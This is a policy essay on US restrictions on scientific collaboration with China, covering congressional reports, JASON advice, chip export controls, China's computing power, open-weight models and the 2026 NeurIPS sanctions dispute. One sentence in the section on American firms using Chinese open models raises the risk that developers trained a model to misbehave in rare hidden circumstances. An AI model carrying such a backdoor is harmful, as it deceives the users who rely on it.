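The officials and lawmakers behind these bans argue that joint research helps the Chinese military. *Does scientific collaboration with China make America stronger or more vulnerable?*, a Brookings debate from November 2026, presents experts who disagree, but collaboration could easily do both, since a project can teach American scientists something and still help a Chinese weapons laboratory. Restriction protects the United States if it denies the Chinese military useful knowledge that it couldn't easily get another way, and if that benefit outweighs the loss of knowledge and people to America.

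### What congressional investigators found

The House Select Committee on the CCP has made the most detailed case for restriction. Its *Fox in the Henhouse* (released by the committee's Republicans in September 2025, according to AP's *Pentagon-funded research at colleges has aided the Chinese military*) found about 1,400 papers, published over two years, that acknowledged Pentagon support and had a Chinese partner. In more than 700 of these, the partner belonged to what the committee calls China's defence research and industrial base.

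Some of these partnerships are hard to defend. The US Air Force and Navy helped pay for a 2025 paper on two-dimensional materials, which have uses in quantum sensing and secure communications. Its co-authors included researchers at China's National University of Defense Technology, which answers directly to the commission that runs the Chinese armed forces. The Commerce Department had put that university on the Entity List ten years earlier.

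The committee also obtained documents that it attributes to the Chinese Academy of Engineering, a government body. The documents credit a 12-year partnership with an American professor, who had also worked on Pentagon-funded research, with "leading China to develop new materials and technologies for cutting-edge defense weapons". This is better evidence than a count of joint papers because the claim of military benefit comes from the Chinese side, although an institution that wants credit for a partnership may exaggerate its results.

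The best-known case dates from 2006, when a Duke University laboratory with Air Force funding built a prototype "invisibility cloak" that could hide objects from microwaves. Ruopeng Liu, a Chinese doctoral student on the project, encouraged the laboratory to work with one in China, and the faculty agreed. The committee alleges that Liu also sent unpublished research to China without Duke's knowledge, and that the university lost patents and licensing income as a result. American prosecutors never charged Liu. By 2018 Chinese state media were reporting mass production of similar materials, which the committee thinks were probably meant for the J-20 stealth fighter.

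*Containment Breach*, a December 2025 report by the House Select Committee on China, identified about 4,350 more papers that the Energy Department had supported over the same two years, about 2,200 of them with defence-linked partners. These papers are a small part of all joint research. American and Chinese scientists wrote about 45,000 papers together in 2022. At that rate, the Pentagon papers would be about 1.6 percent of two years' joint output and the Energy Department papers about 5 percent.

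The committee has not always been careful with its figures. Its press release, the House Select Committee on China's *New Investigative Report Uncovers Billions in Taxpayer Money* (2025), put the number of defence-linked Pentagon papers at about 800, while *Chairman Moolenaar's Opening Statement* (Moolenaar, 2026) put the total for the same report at about 2,400. The release's headline refers to billions of dollars that funded the "Chinese military apparatus", but the $2.5 billion in the release is the value of the Pentagon-funded projects behind the papers. A Chinese co-author on one of those papers doesn't mean that money spent in an American laboratory reached the Chinese army.

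The count also depends on a broad definition of defence links, which covers every university that China's defence-industry regulator helps to run, such as Shanghai Jiao Tong, whatever the subject of the paper. In one of the report's case studies, the committee objected to two papers on neural mechanisms that scientists at Washington University in St. Louis wrote with Peng Cheng Laboratory, because the laboratory also hosts facilities for practising cyber attack and defence. The committee answers critics of this broad approach by arguing that everything the Pentagon funds could have a military use. That is reasonable for the Pentagon, which funds research to equip soldiers, but less so for an agency that funds research on subjects such as coral reefs.

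Even by this definition, nearly half of the Pentagon-funded papers had no defence-linked partner. The committee's evidence therefore supports a ban on working with particular institutions much better than it supports the budget office's proposed rule, which would cover the whole country.

### Partners who may not be free to refuse

Supporters of restriction also argue that a Chinese partner's character matters less than the system they work in. Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. A Chinese professor may sincerely promise to keep a dataset private, but has little legal ground for refusing an intelligence officer who asks for it. The law adds much less risk when the partners intend to publish everything.

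Chinese ministries have also asked citizens abroad to help. One directive cited by the committee encourages Chinese scholars overseas to do commissioned research for Chinese organisations, use foreign laboratories for projects at home, and file patents in China for discoveries made elsewhere. The committee uses such documents to answer the charge of racial profiling, arguing that Beijing itself singles out people of Chinese descent. The directives explain why an investigator might look at a scientist's Chinese contracts, but they don't show how many scholars complied, and they can't justify suspicion of people whose only connection to China is a surname. Flynn and colleagues found that ethnically Chinese researchers with no recorded ties to Chinese science also published less after 2016.

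Miles Yu of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, wrote in The Washington Times (2026) that Chinese universities are "instruments of national power" and not independent bodies. In his view, American scholars of China who want to keep visiting have a reason to stay within limits that Beijing accepts, and Beijing has shut out critics such as the literary scholar Perry Link. He also objected to the imbalance in student numbers, which he put at about 300 Chinese students in the United States for every American student in China. The latest comparable Open Doors figures imply a ratio of about 160 to 1.

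Yu cites Chinese government statistics showing that nearly 90 percent of those who study in advanced economies go home. Pei writes that about 90 percent of Chinese science and engineering doctorates stay in America for at least ten years. Both figures can be right, because most Chinese students abroad take bachelor's or master's degrees, but Pei's matters more for laboratories.

Unequal access can be a reason to bargain as well as to leave. Anna Puglisi, a former American counterintelligence official, told a National Academies meeting that scientific collaboration with China should depend on transparency and reciprocity. She rejected the common argument that the United States needs China to work on problems such as climate change, but she wanted dialogue to continue. A complete break would further reduce Americans' access to Chinese archives, laboratories and data, so it makes sense mainly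 if the present access is worth almost nothing.

### What JASON advised

JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the US government, reported on research security to the National Science Foundation in 2019, 2022 and 2024. The first report, *Fundamental Research Security* (2019), drew on classified as well as public sources. It found real problems with hidden commitments, secrecy and one-sided collaborations involving Chinese institutions, but called the scale of the problem "poorly defined". According to the Federation of American Scientists, some JASON members had seen foreign scholars pass on sensitive information from their own research groups. They also thought that some of what intelligence agencies called theft was ordinary sharing between colleagues.

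JASON therefore recommended that universities and the foundation treat a failure to disclose foreign commitments as seriously as scientific misconduct. It advised against closing off whole fields. The advice suits the China Initiative's academic cases, which were mostly about disclosure. Enforcing disclosure would do less to stop a student who deliberately sends unpublished work abroad.

By 2024 JASON was more pessimistic about China. Its report that year, *Safeguarding the Research Enterprise*, warned that Beijing was directing basic research towards military needs and limiting what information could leave the country, which "may severely limit the benefits" of working with Chinese institutions. Both countries try to turn civilian inventions to military use, but the American government relies mostly on grants and voluntary agreements, while the Chinese government can direct universities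 and companies to take part.

JASON still opposed broad controls. It wanted the foundation to judge each proposal separately, because two projects in the same narrow field can carry very different risks. The lead researcher and a foundation official would ask whether releasing the work could have a "significant, direct, and predictable impact on national security", and how close it was to practical use. If the risk was serious, they would agree on safeguards with the university. JASON expected formal controls to raise costs and drive some researchers away. It added that protecting American research would not be enough to keep the United States ahead, because China's progress would increasingly come from its own laboratories.

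The American government faced a similar choice in the Cold War. In 1982 a National Academy of Sciences panel found that open scientific communication posed no material danger of near-term military use by the Soviet Union, compared with other ways that technology leaked. Three years later President Reagan directed that basic research should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and that the government should classify whatever it needed to protect. JASON thought these principles still held. But few Soviet scientists worked in American laboratories in 1982 (Yu made the same point about Soviet students), and civilian research was usually further from military use, so the panel's finding can't settle how much risk a much larger exchange with China carries.

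### Does China still need American science?

Restricting exchange can slow a rival only if the rival still needs what it loses. Chen and Esposito (2026), in *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation*, tested this by tracing the scientific ideas in Chinese patents. They looked for scientific phrases that the patents share with earlier papers, because citations in Chinese patents favour Chinese-language papers and are sparse before 2010.

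Chen and Esposito searched machine-translated titles and abstracts of 6.7 million invention patents produced in China. They looked for phrases from a dictionary of more than 27 million terms that first appeared in scientific papers after 1900, then linked patents to earlier papers with the same phrases. This matched 6.4 million patents to 38 million papers. Each phrase in a patent counts once, and the papers that contain it share the credit equally.

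Suppose, with invented numbers, that a battery patent contains two phrases. Ten earlier papers use the first phrase, four of them American and three Chinese. Two earlier papers use the second, and both are Chinese. Credit for each phrase is split evenly among the papers that use it, so American papers get 0.4 of the first phrase and none of the second, or 20 percent of the total. Chinese papers get 0.3 of the first and all of the second, or 65 percent. Papers from other countries get the remaining 15 percent.

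In patents filed in 2000, Chinese papers received 1 percent of the credit and American papers 32 percent. The Chinese share passed the American one in 2021. The table shows the shares for 2025. Its last two rows count only the country where each phrase first appeared.

| Credit for phrases in Chinese patents, 2025 | Chinese papers | American papers |
|---|---|---|
| All phrases | 26% | 17% |
| Only papers in the most cited journals | 27% | 22% |
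| Pairs of phrases | 33% | 14% |
| Combinations of four or more phrases | 41% | 12% |
| Patents in critical technologies | 24% | 18% |
| First use of phrases more than ten years old | 3% | 41% |
| First use of newer phrases | 46% | 12% |

China's large lead in combinations of phrases suggests that it is strongest in detailed, specialised knowledge, since combinations are more specific than single phrases. Among the critical technologies, American papers still led narrowly in biotechnology, quantum technology and high-performance computing. The results also held for patents from 14 leading Chinese companies and universities. Translation errors probably don't explain the result, because for inventions patented in both countries, Chen and Esposito found that Chinese papers received 23 percent of the credit using the translated Chinese text and 21 percent using the English text filed in America.

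The most serious weakness is that a country gets more credit by publishing more. If an American team coined a phrase in 1985 that has since appeared in 100 American papers and 150 Chinese ones, a Chinese inventor who learned the idea from the original American paper would still add more to the Chinese share than to the American one. Chen and Esposito say that much of the change comes from Chinese scientists publishing many papers on old foreign ideas. Their best defence is that a country with thousands of its own papers on a subject has plenty of people who understand it and no longer needs the foreign source. That seems right for published ideas, though it makes 26 percent a poor estimate of how much Chinese inventors learned from Chinese science.

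A shared phrase also doesn't prove that the inventor read any of the papers, though earlier research found that such links agree well with what research managers say about their reliance on science. Chen and Esposito assign each paper to the country of its last author, usually the senior scientist, so a paper by four Americans and a professor in Nanjing counts as Chinese if the professor is listed last. Chinese scientists lead a growing share of joint teams, so some of China's measured self-reliance may come from collaborations that the new bans would end.

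The finding about new phrases matters most for policy but is the most fragile. If several papers introduced a phrase in the same year, Chen and Esposito chose one of them at random as the origin. If an American team named a method in January and nine Chinese papers used it by December, the method would have a nine in ten chance of counting as Chinese. The error favours whichever country publishes most in a field. The papers come from a database copied in January 2024, so the study can't trace the newest ideas in patents from 2024 and 2025. The patent records for 2025 are also incomplete. New phrases are a small part of the total, and the typical phrase in a Chinese patent first appeared in a paper about four decades earlier.

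Visa rules and other restrictions can't take back American ideas published in the 1980s. Current restrictions mostly affect unpublished knowledge, which comparing the words in published texts can't detect. Aghion and colleagues found that Chinese researchers who lost American partners wrote fewer of the most cited papers, which suggests that unpublished knowledge still mattered recently. China can therefore be largely self-reliant in ordinary invention and still learn from Americans at the frontier of research.

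An average over millions of patents, most of which presumably have nothing to do with weapons, also can't rule out a few transfers of great military value. If the committee is right about Duke, that transfer needed only one student. In July 2026 Moolenaar argued that taxpayers shouldn't pay for research with China's defence institutions. Someone could agree with him even if China didn't depend on American science and its military would have made the same discoveries by itself a year later.

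The restrictions also harm American security in some ways. In a Washington Post report cited by Global Times, Tobin Smith of the Association of American Universities said that some members of Congress still imagine a Soviet-style rival that lags in most fields, although the United States is "no longer the leader in many areas of science". Shih and Wagner argued that limiting collaboration will not make Western economies more competitive. The economist Nancy Qian wrote in *Can America win the new race for scientific leadership?* that America used export controls in the Cold War but relied more on funding research and recruiting foreign scientists. She thinks China is now following that strategy while Washington cuts research money.

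Losing people may matter as much as losing papers. Flynn and colleagues count roughly 5,760 doctoral students as missing. If nine in ten of them would have stayed for ten years, as earlier graduates did, the United States lost about 5,200 scientists. The true number may be lower, because worsening relations would probably have led more of them to go home. Any assessment of a policy meant to keep skills from China has to include the skills the United States loses as a result.

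### Losing sight of Chinese research

Simon and Wagner also warn that restricting exchange may leave Americans unaware of what Chinese scientists can do. China produced 27 percent of the world's scientific articles in 2024, by their figures. They fear that a country cut off from this work could face "technological surprise", particularly in manufacturing, where much of the knowledge concerns running processes at scale and seldom appears in journals. They cite joint earthquake research as a low-risk project that also showed Americans how well China collects data.

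Simon and Wagner claim that the United States often learns more about Chinese capabilities from contact between scientists than from intelligence collection. Outsiders can't check this, because intelligence agencies don't publish what they know. But a research partner in China may know things that a published paper leaves out, such as which laboratory's results other Chinese scientists distrust, or that a new machine works only half the time.

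Americans could also learn much more about Chinese research by reading Chinese papers, which they seldom cite. A government worried about being surprised by Chinese advances could pay people to translate and read these papers, at no risk of passing anything to the Chinese military. This would not reveal unpublished work, and Beijing can restrict access to published papers too. JASON cited the loss of foreign access to CNKI, the Chinese academic database, as a reason to doubt that collaboration would remain worthwhile. Even the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours engagement, acknowledges that China's political controls and data rules make foreign researchers hesitate.

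American advocates who try to reassure Congress by promoting joint projects as a way to watch Chinese laboratories could make Chinese universities less willing to take part. In 2018 the FBI's director told Congress that China used professors, scientists and students as "nontraditional collectors" of information. Chinese security officials can make the same complaint about projects promoted this way, and China's broader Counter-Espionage Law gives them more ways to act on it.

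The benefit of seeing what Chinese researchers are doing is also likely to be smallest in weapons research, where their institutions have the most reason to hide their best work. It is probably larger in fields such as batteries, where Chinese companies lead and American firms want to learn from them. This benefit is therefore a better reason to keep civilian partnerships than to keep those with defence universities.

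### Choosing by partner, topic or project

Simon and Wagner's alternative is "smart openness", which would sort research topics into green, amber and red lists. Researchers could collaborate freely on green topics, including earthquake science, climate observation and most biomedical research. Amber topics, including some kinds of AI and robotics, would need safeguards such as secure computing systems and a short independent review before publication. Red topics, such as hypersonic weapons and the most advanced chipmaking, would be closed.

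Before starting a project, researchers would enter its partners, funding and data plans in a secure registry. Green projects would receive automatic approval, and an expert panel would examine amber ones. No one could draw on a grant without a registration number. Agencies would also measure reciprocity, for example by counting the hours each side spent on the other's instruments, and would review the lists every year. Simon and Wagner take much of this from the 2024 Science and Technology Agreement, which covers only government agencies, and would extend it to universities.

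A 2025 paper on Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model of choices under uncertainty, shows how the proposals differ. Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin and Arizona State University wrote it with co-authors at Shanghai Jiao Tong and Beihang universities. The U.S. Navy partly funded the work under a grant about protecting swarms of autonomous machines from attack. Beihang has been on the Entity List since 2001 because of its work on rockets and drones.

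- The House bill, SIRA, would forbid federal money for the paper because of Beihang, whatever the mathematics was for.
- Simon and Wagner would put general optimisation methods on the amber list and targeting systems on the red one, so the subject alone would not rule it out. They would also check partners against the Entity List, which might.
- JASON would ask whether publishing this particular work could directly and predictably harm national security. For a general mathematical result the answer is probably no.

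A ban by partner is the easiest to enforce, since a university can look up a name, but it blocks harmless work and misses dangerous work with unlisted partners. Judging each project separately is more accurate but requires predicting how research will be used, which is hardest at an early stage. The Duke cloak might have passed JASON's test in 2006 because it was a long way from use on an aircraft. JASON also advised the National Science Foundation against keeping a comprehensive list of sensitive topics because research changes too quickly, and the same objection applies to Simon and Wagner's lists.

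In April 2026 the same pair revised their proposal in the Quincy Institute's *Community Guidelines for Smart Openness in US Research Collaboration*. The new version is voluntary, and scientists in each field would decide what belongs in the middle category, now called yellow. Scientists know the subject better than officials do, but they also have an interest in keeping their own partnerships. Other middle positions leave more decisions to governments. *Finding Safe Zones for Science*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recommends cooperating in areas where the gains are large and cooperation could survive political shocks. CSIS's *Research Collaboration in an Era of Strategic Competition* recommends as much openness as security allows, along with more American spending on science.

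A registry might frighten researchers as well as protect them. Most of the scientists in Xie and colleagues' survey who wanted to avoid federal grants feared legal liability for mistakes on forms, and a registry would add another form. Reciprocity would also be difficult to enforce. A Chinese university can promise to share its data, but a regulator may later classify the data as "important" and bar it from leaving the country.

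All of these schemes also need people who will judge a low-risk project by its risk. *The China Penalty Is Quietly Reshaping American Science*, from Stanford University's research centre SCCEI, describes a survey of 1,249 American policymakers and foreign policy experts. They were asked about a proposed collaboration with either a Chinese or a German partner, and 68 percent supported the German version without conditions, compared with 28 percent for the Chinese one. The wider study found a penalty for Chinese partners in every field it tested, including environmental science, and even among scientists who had worked with Chinese colleagues. Some of that caution may be justified, but a project on a green list would still need someone willing to approve it.

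## What has separation done to AI development?

In artificial intelligence, the two governments restrict goods tightly, but many ideas still cross the border. Washington limits China's access to the chips needed to train AI models, while Chinese and American engineers can read the same papers, copy the same code and download many of each other's models. The controls have left Chinese developers with a small fraction of the computing power that American developers have. Their models lag by much less, partly because the developers can still learn from American work.

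### How the chip controls bind

The best-known controls stop the sale of finished chips. After the first controls in October 2022, Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, made a slower version for China called the H800. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on it. The US government restricted the H800 a year after the first controls. In 2025 it began to require licences for the H20, another Nvidia chip designed for China, and Nvidia took a charge of several billion dollars on its unsold stock (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026, *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*).

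Other controls make it hard for China to manufacture equivalents. The Dutch company ASML does not ship China its most advanced machines for printing circuits, so SMIC, China's main chip manufacturer, has to use older ones. The investment commentator Heffernan reports in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* that the Center for a New American Security estimates that about 26 percent of the chips from SMIC's 7-nanometre process work, compared with 90 percent at TSMC in Taiwan.

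Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that feeds data to the processor. Epoch AI expects that in 2028 Nvidia will have about 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei's domestic supply, and will get about 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Huawei's output from domestic memory would therefore be about 1 percent of Nvidia's. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times its domestic supply, it would have about as much memory as Nvidia but produce a ninth as much computing power.

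Software is another obstacle. AI programmers mostly work with CUDA, Nvidia's toolkit, and the Chinese alternatives are unstable and poorly documented, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Much of what engineers know about making AI run fast is tacit and specific to Nvidia's products, so a Chinese company that switches to Huawei chips can no longer use some of its staff's experience.

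Washington has loosened one control. According to ServerNews, since January 2026 it has considered applications to sell China the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, if the seller meets conditions such as independent testing in the United States. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, opposes such sales and calculates that three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than its own factories could produce until at least 2028 or 2029.

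Beijing has also restricted the use of American chips. According to Heffernan, two sources told Reuters that Chinese regulators had ordered new data centres with any state funding to use only domestic AI chips. The Chinese government has therefore chosen some of the shortage, accepting weaker chips now in the hope of building an industry that Washington can't cut off.

### How much computing power China lacks

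Researchers usually measure computing power in H100-equivalents. They divide a chip's peak speed by that of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. The measure ignores memory and the connections between chips, so it overstates the performance of a system built from many weak ones.

Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI data centres. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), updated in November, estimates its computing power at 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is only about 7 percent of the computing power at Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. Epoch AI used satellite images of the cooling towers to work out how much heat they could remove, and from that how much electricity the chips use. It estimated which chips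 were inside from Huawei's sales.

Chips, rather than electricity, limit Chinese data centres. Xataka reports that Nvidia's latest chips do about 2.5 times as much computing as Chinese chips for the same power, so a Chinese data centre would have about 40 percent of the computing power of an American one with the same electricity supply. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued that China can make up the difference by linking more chips together, because it has plenty of energy. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* replies that China can't make enough of the right chips. Most of the ordinary chips it mass-produces go into things like cars and washing machines, and much of Huawei's production still relies on TSMC parts that it stockpiled before the controls tightened.

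The national totals are larger because Chinese companies also use imported, smuggled and rented chips. The table lists these totals alongside the two Huawei sites and Colossus 2.

| | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Huawei's Horinger site, August 2026 | 81,000 |
| Horinger, early 2028 (projected) | 141,000 |
| Huawei's Wuhu site, December 2027 (planned) | 151,000 |
| Colossus 2, 2026 | about 1.15 million |
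| All of China, April 2026 (ChinaTalk) | 2.5 to 2.8 million |
| All of China, October 2026 (Institute for Progress) | 4.6 million |
| All of China, 2027 (Institute for Progress forecast) | 8.8 million |

The two national estimates for 2026 differ partly because they are six months apart and probably also because they use different counting methods. The Institute for Progress expects about 65 percent of China's computing power in 2027 to come from American-designed chips, and 2.8 million of the 8.8 million H100-equivalents to come from chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The forecast predates the November 2026 licence rule on remote access, which could considerably reduce the rented portion if Washington can enforce it.

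The same institute estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training AI as China, but that its best models are only about six and a half months ahead. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that the institute would expect a lead of about 13 months from computing power alone. The institute attributes the difference to distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers to many questions. American officials have accused Chinese companies of doing this aggressively, and Beijing rejects the accusation.

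By these figures, distillation helps Chinese developers as much as quadrupling their computing power for training would, assuming each doubling adds the same amount to the lead. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so each is worth a little over three months, and the six and a half months recovered through distillation equal two doublings. The institute wants tighter controls on China's access to chips, so it has some interest in attributing China's progress to copying, and better Chinese research could account for part of the six and a half months. The lead also varies by task. Heffernan reports that American and British government testers found that Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model released in July 2026, performed well below the newest American models in cyber security.

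### Getting by with fewer chips

Developers can also save chips by reducing the memory and computation needed to train and run models. One common method is to store a model's parameters, the numbers it learns in training, less precisely. A model with 400 billion parameters takes up 800 gigabytes if each uses 16 bits. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the model needs ten of them. At 4 bits per parameter, it takes up 200 gigabytes and fits on three, usually with a small loss of quality. Another method adapts an existing model to a new task by training a small set of extra parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged.

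Jin and colleagues found that after the controls of October 2022, Chinese researchers increased their output of papers on such methods relative to American researchers. They counted papers without adjusting for the rapid growth of Chinese AI research overall, so part of the increase might have appeared in any topic. The shift is still plausible, since companies short of chips have the most to gain from them. But once a Chinese team publishes a method, an American laboratory with far more chips can use it too.

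Chinese developers have also gradually begun to use domestic chips. Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing AI models, reports in *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train new ones. Running a finished model is easier than training one because it needs less coordination between chips. The Chinese delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China examines in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. Horinger runs on about 113,000 Huawei chips.

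### Did the controls push China towards open models?

Many Chinese companies release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. In 2024, Alibaba released more than 100 models in its Qwen 2.5 family. A user who has downloaded such a model can keep using it even if either government later restricts access, so threats to cut off foreign technology could make open models more attractive.

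Jin and colleagues tested this idea on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. They counted how often developers copied projects connected with language models into their own accounts in the weeks around four American policy events: the CHIPS Act of August 2022, which subsidised American chipmaking, and the chip controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. Copying rose by 0.143 copies per project per week among developers they classed as Chinese (about one extra copy every seven weeks) and by 0.012 among those they classed as American (about one every 83 weeks).

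This correlation does not prove that the controls caused the copying. Jin and colleagues did not know where each developer lived, so they counted copies made up to hour 17 of the day as Chinese and later ones as American. GitHub's public records use Universal Time. If Jin and colleagues did not convert it, their Chinese group includes the whole European working day and the American morning. The Chinese window is also three times as long as the American one, though that alone can't explain a rise 12 times as large.

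Other news in the same weeks could also have increased copying. DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024, just over three weeks after the last of the four events. Jin and colleagues compared language-model projects with other software, which rules out a general rise in Chinese activity on GitHub as the cause, but not excitement about a particular model.

China's support for open software also began before the controls. Government plans encouraged it in 2015 and 2021, and companies had their own reasons to release free models, which attract users and outside programmers who improve them. The controls may have strengthened an existing policy.

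### Chinese models in American hands

Chinese AI work reaches the United States through open-weight models, which require no visa, joint paper or shipment. Jin and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of AI papers for the names of well-known open models and found that American and Chinese researchers mentioned Chinese ones at broadly similar rates. Researchers at American companies mentioned them too. Chinese developers have also made heavy use of American open models such as Meta's Llama.

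Jin and colleagues compared 189 official Chinese and American model releases with 1,792 versions that other developers had adapted from them, and found that the best adapted versions repeatedly matched or beat the originals on standard tests. An American programmer who improves Alibaba's Qwen and posts the result is in effect collaborating with the company's engineers, but this work is not included in counts of joint papers.

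A colleague could still explain a good deal that a model's parameters leave out. The parameters seldom come with the training data, and they don't record failed experiments. Technical reports from DeepSeek and others fill some of these gaps. Delip Rao, an AI researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Wire China that innovations from DeepSeek and Qwen had changed practice across the industry.

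American patents often mention Llama, ChatGPT and Claude but rarely mention Chinese models. Jin and colleagues suspect that company lawyers prefer not to disclose the use of Chinese technology. Another possible reason is that the US patent office normally publishes applications 18 months after filing. DeepSeek's models became famous in January 2025, so applications for many inventions that use them would not have appeared until the second half of 2026.

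In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of these models that names users including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. The chairmen call the trend a security risk and warn that companies would need years to remove the models later. They want to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models as an alternative.

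The objection about removal is strong, because a company that builds its products around a model has to retest everything when it replaces the model. Relying on a downloaded model is still safer than relying on Chinese gallium, since Beijing can't recall a file the way it can stop a shipment. The model also runs on the user's own computers and need not send data to China. The remaining danger is that its developers may have trained it to misbehave in rare circumstances, which outsiders would find hard to detect. The chairmen's narrower proposal, to keep the models out of sensitive systems, addresses that danger fairly well.

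### The NeurIPS dispute

Researchers also exchange ideas at conferences, which in AI matter as much as journals do in other sciences. In 2025 NeurIPS received 21,575 valid submissions for its main programme and accepted 5,290. According to an analysis that The Wire China cites, China overtook the United States that year in papers presented, and Tsinghua University replaced Google as the largest contributor.

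On 23 March 2026 the organisers of NeurIPS published the handbook for the next conference. They wrote that American law prevented the California foundation that runs it from accepting or publishing work by anyone on the government's list of Specially Designated Nationals, or by anyone affiliated with them. Americans may not deal with people or organisations on that list. But the handbook linked to a much broader sanctions database, which included the Chinese AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk. Huawei and SenseTime also appeared to be shut out, and the wording about affiliates seemed to exclude their collaborators as well.

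Chinese scientific societies responded within days. On 25 March the China Computer Federation asked Chinese researchers not to submit papers or provide services to NeurIPS. It threatened to drop the conference from its list of recommended venues, a list that Chinese institutions use to help judge publications, unless the organisers corrected the rule. The next day the Chinese Association of Automation announced that it would remove NeurIPS from its own list, without setting such a condition, according to HK01's *國際學術會議NeurIPS依美國制裁名單禁投稿 多個中國機構反擊*. Senior researchers resigned from roles at the conference, as Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reported.

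The organisers reversed the rule after four days, on 27 March. They blamed a miscommunication with their lawyers and said they had meant to apply only the narrower list. Global Times' *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy* put the number of sanctioned Chinese entities at 873, but its count may include the broader database. The current NeurIPS 2026 handbook has one line on institutional eligibility, which refers authors to US State Department guidelines.

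The China Computer Federation accepted the explanation and did not join the continuing boycott, according to Dagens. The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the umbrella body for Chinese scientific societies, however, held its position. In its *Statement* (2026), issued on the day of the reversal, CAST stopped funding scholars to attend the 2026 conference and said it would not count papers accepted there as representative work in applications for its own projects.

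CAST's penalty covers only projects that CAST funds, so a university can still count a NeurIPS paper towards promotion. CAST also promised to recognise a paper's influence if one of the national societies had evaluated it fairly, so the computer federation could credit the same papers.

Some researchers were still wary. A Chinese scientist who had helped run the conference's reviewing told The Wire China that many of his peers had decided not to submit, fearing that their papers would look "politically incorrect" and harm their careers. The scientist also said that CAST and other national bodies had asked organisers of Chinese AI conferences how they could become more competitive. Lijun Wu, a Chinese member of the 2026 organising committee, wrote that "we cannot always tie our destiny to rules formulated by others."

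NeurIPS opens in Sydney on 6 December 2026, with satellite sites in Paris and Atlanta, so there are no attendance figures yet. The organisers received 477 workshop proposals, significantly more than in 2025 (NeurIPS, 2026), but did not break the number down by country. They gave no submission total for the main programme in their October newsletter. The share of accepted papers from China will be the first good test of the boycott.

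The China Computer Federation had downgraded the AI conference IJCAI in its rankings, yet Chinese researchers submitted more papers to it than anyone else in 2026, according to 雷峰网's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*. Visa problems then kept many of them away, although the meeting was in Germany. At ICLR, another AI conference, authors in mainland China had 43.7 percent of accepted papers in 2026 and those in the United States had 31.9 percent, according to 鉅亨網's *AI研究格局巨變*, though American institutions still led among the papers chosen for talks. Researchers had submitted that work before the NeurIPS dispute, so the figures show how much a conference could lose in a real Chinese boycott but not whether one is happening.

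The NeurIPS programme suggests that contact has continued. Its speakers in Sydney include Tie-Yan Liu, head of the Beijing Zhongguancun Academy. He is the first person working at a mainland Chinese university or research institute to give an invited talk at the main venue, according to 网易's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026). Liu spent more than twenty years at Microsoft's research division, an example of how American companies trained Chinese scientists when relations were easier.

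### Joint papers and closed laboratories

Any loss from fewer joint papers depends on how much collaboration itself contributes. *China and the U.S. Produce More Impactful AI Research When Collaborating Together* (AlShebli, Memon and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 5 million AI papers and matched joint papers with similar ones. It found that the two countries' work had more impact when they collaborated than when either worked without the other, and that this had been true since 2000.

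Selection makes the effect of collaboration on citations hard to measure, because scientists choose their partners. Suppose, with invented numbers, that papers by leading scientists receive 50 citations each and other papers receive 10, whether or not the team is international. If leading scientists write 40 percent of the joint papers but only 10 percent of the domestic ones, joint papers will average 26 citations and domestic papers 14, although collaboration has added nothing. Matching reduces the problem by comparing papers with similar recorded characteristics, but it can't remove differences missing from the data, such as a scientist's ambition or the promise of an idea. Colleagues in both countries are also likely to cite a joint paper.

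Aghion and colleagues found that Chinese researchers who had relied on Americans went on to publish fewer papers in top journals. This is better evidence that collaboration improves research because the study followed the same people over time, although it covers all the sciences, not just AI.

Some of the contact that leads to joint AI papers has faded, and this shows up slowly in publication data. Mengye Ren, a computer scientist at New York University, told The Wire China that he saw very few collaborations between the two countries, and that colleagues worried about even giving a talk at a Chinese university. A professor at a leading American public university said it had become very hard to find any applicant from Tsinghua or Peking University. These are two people's impressions, but they fit the decline in joint AI papers since about 2019.

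Fewer ideas reach the open literature partly because of politics, but also because leading American companies publish less now that their research is commercially valuable. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omitted the model's size, training data and training method, citing competition as well as safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back some papers on generative AI for six months. This secrecy reduces the number of papers that American industry researchers could write with anyone, including Chinese partners, and a count of joint papers can't separate its effect from that of government policy. It also keeps the same details from academics in both countries.

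## What has separation done to cooperation on AI safety?

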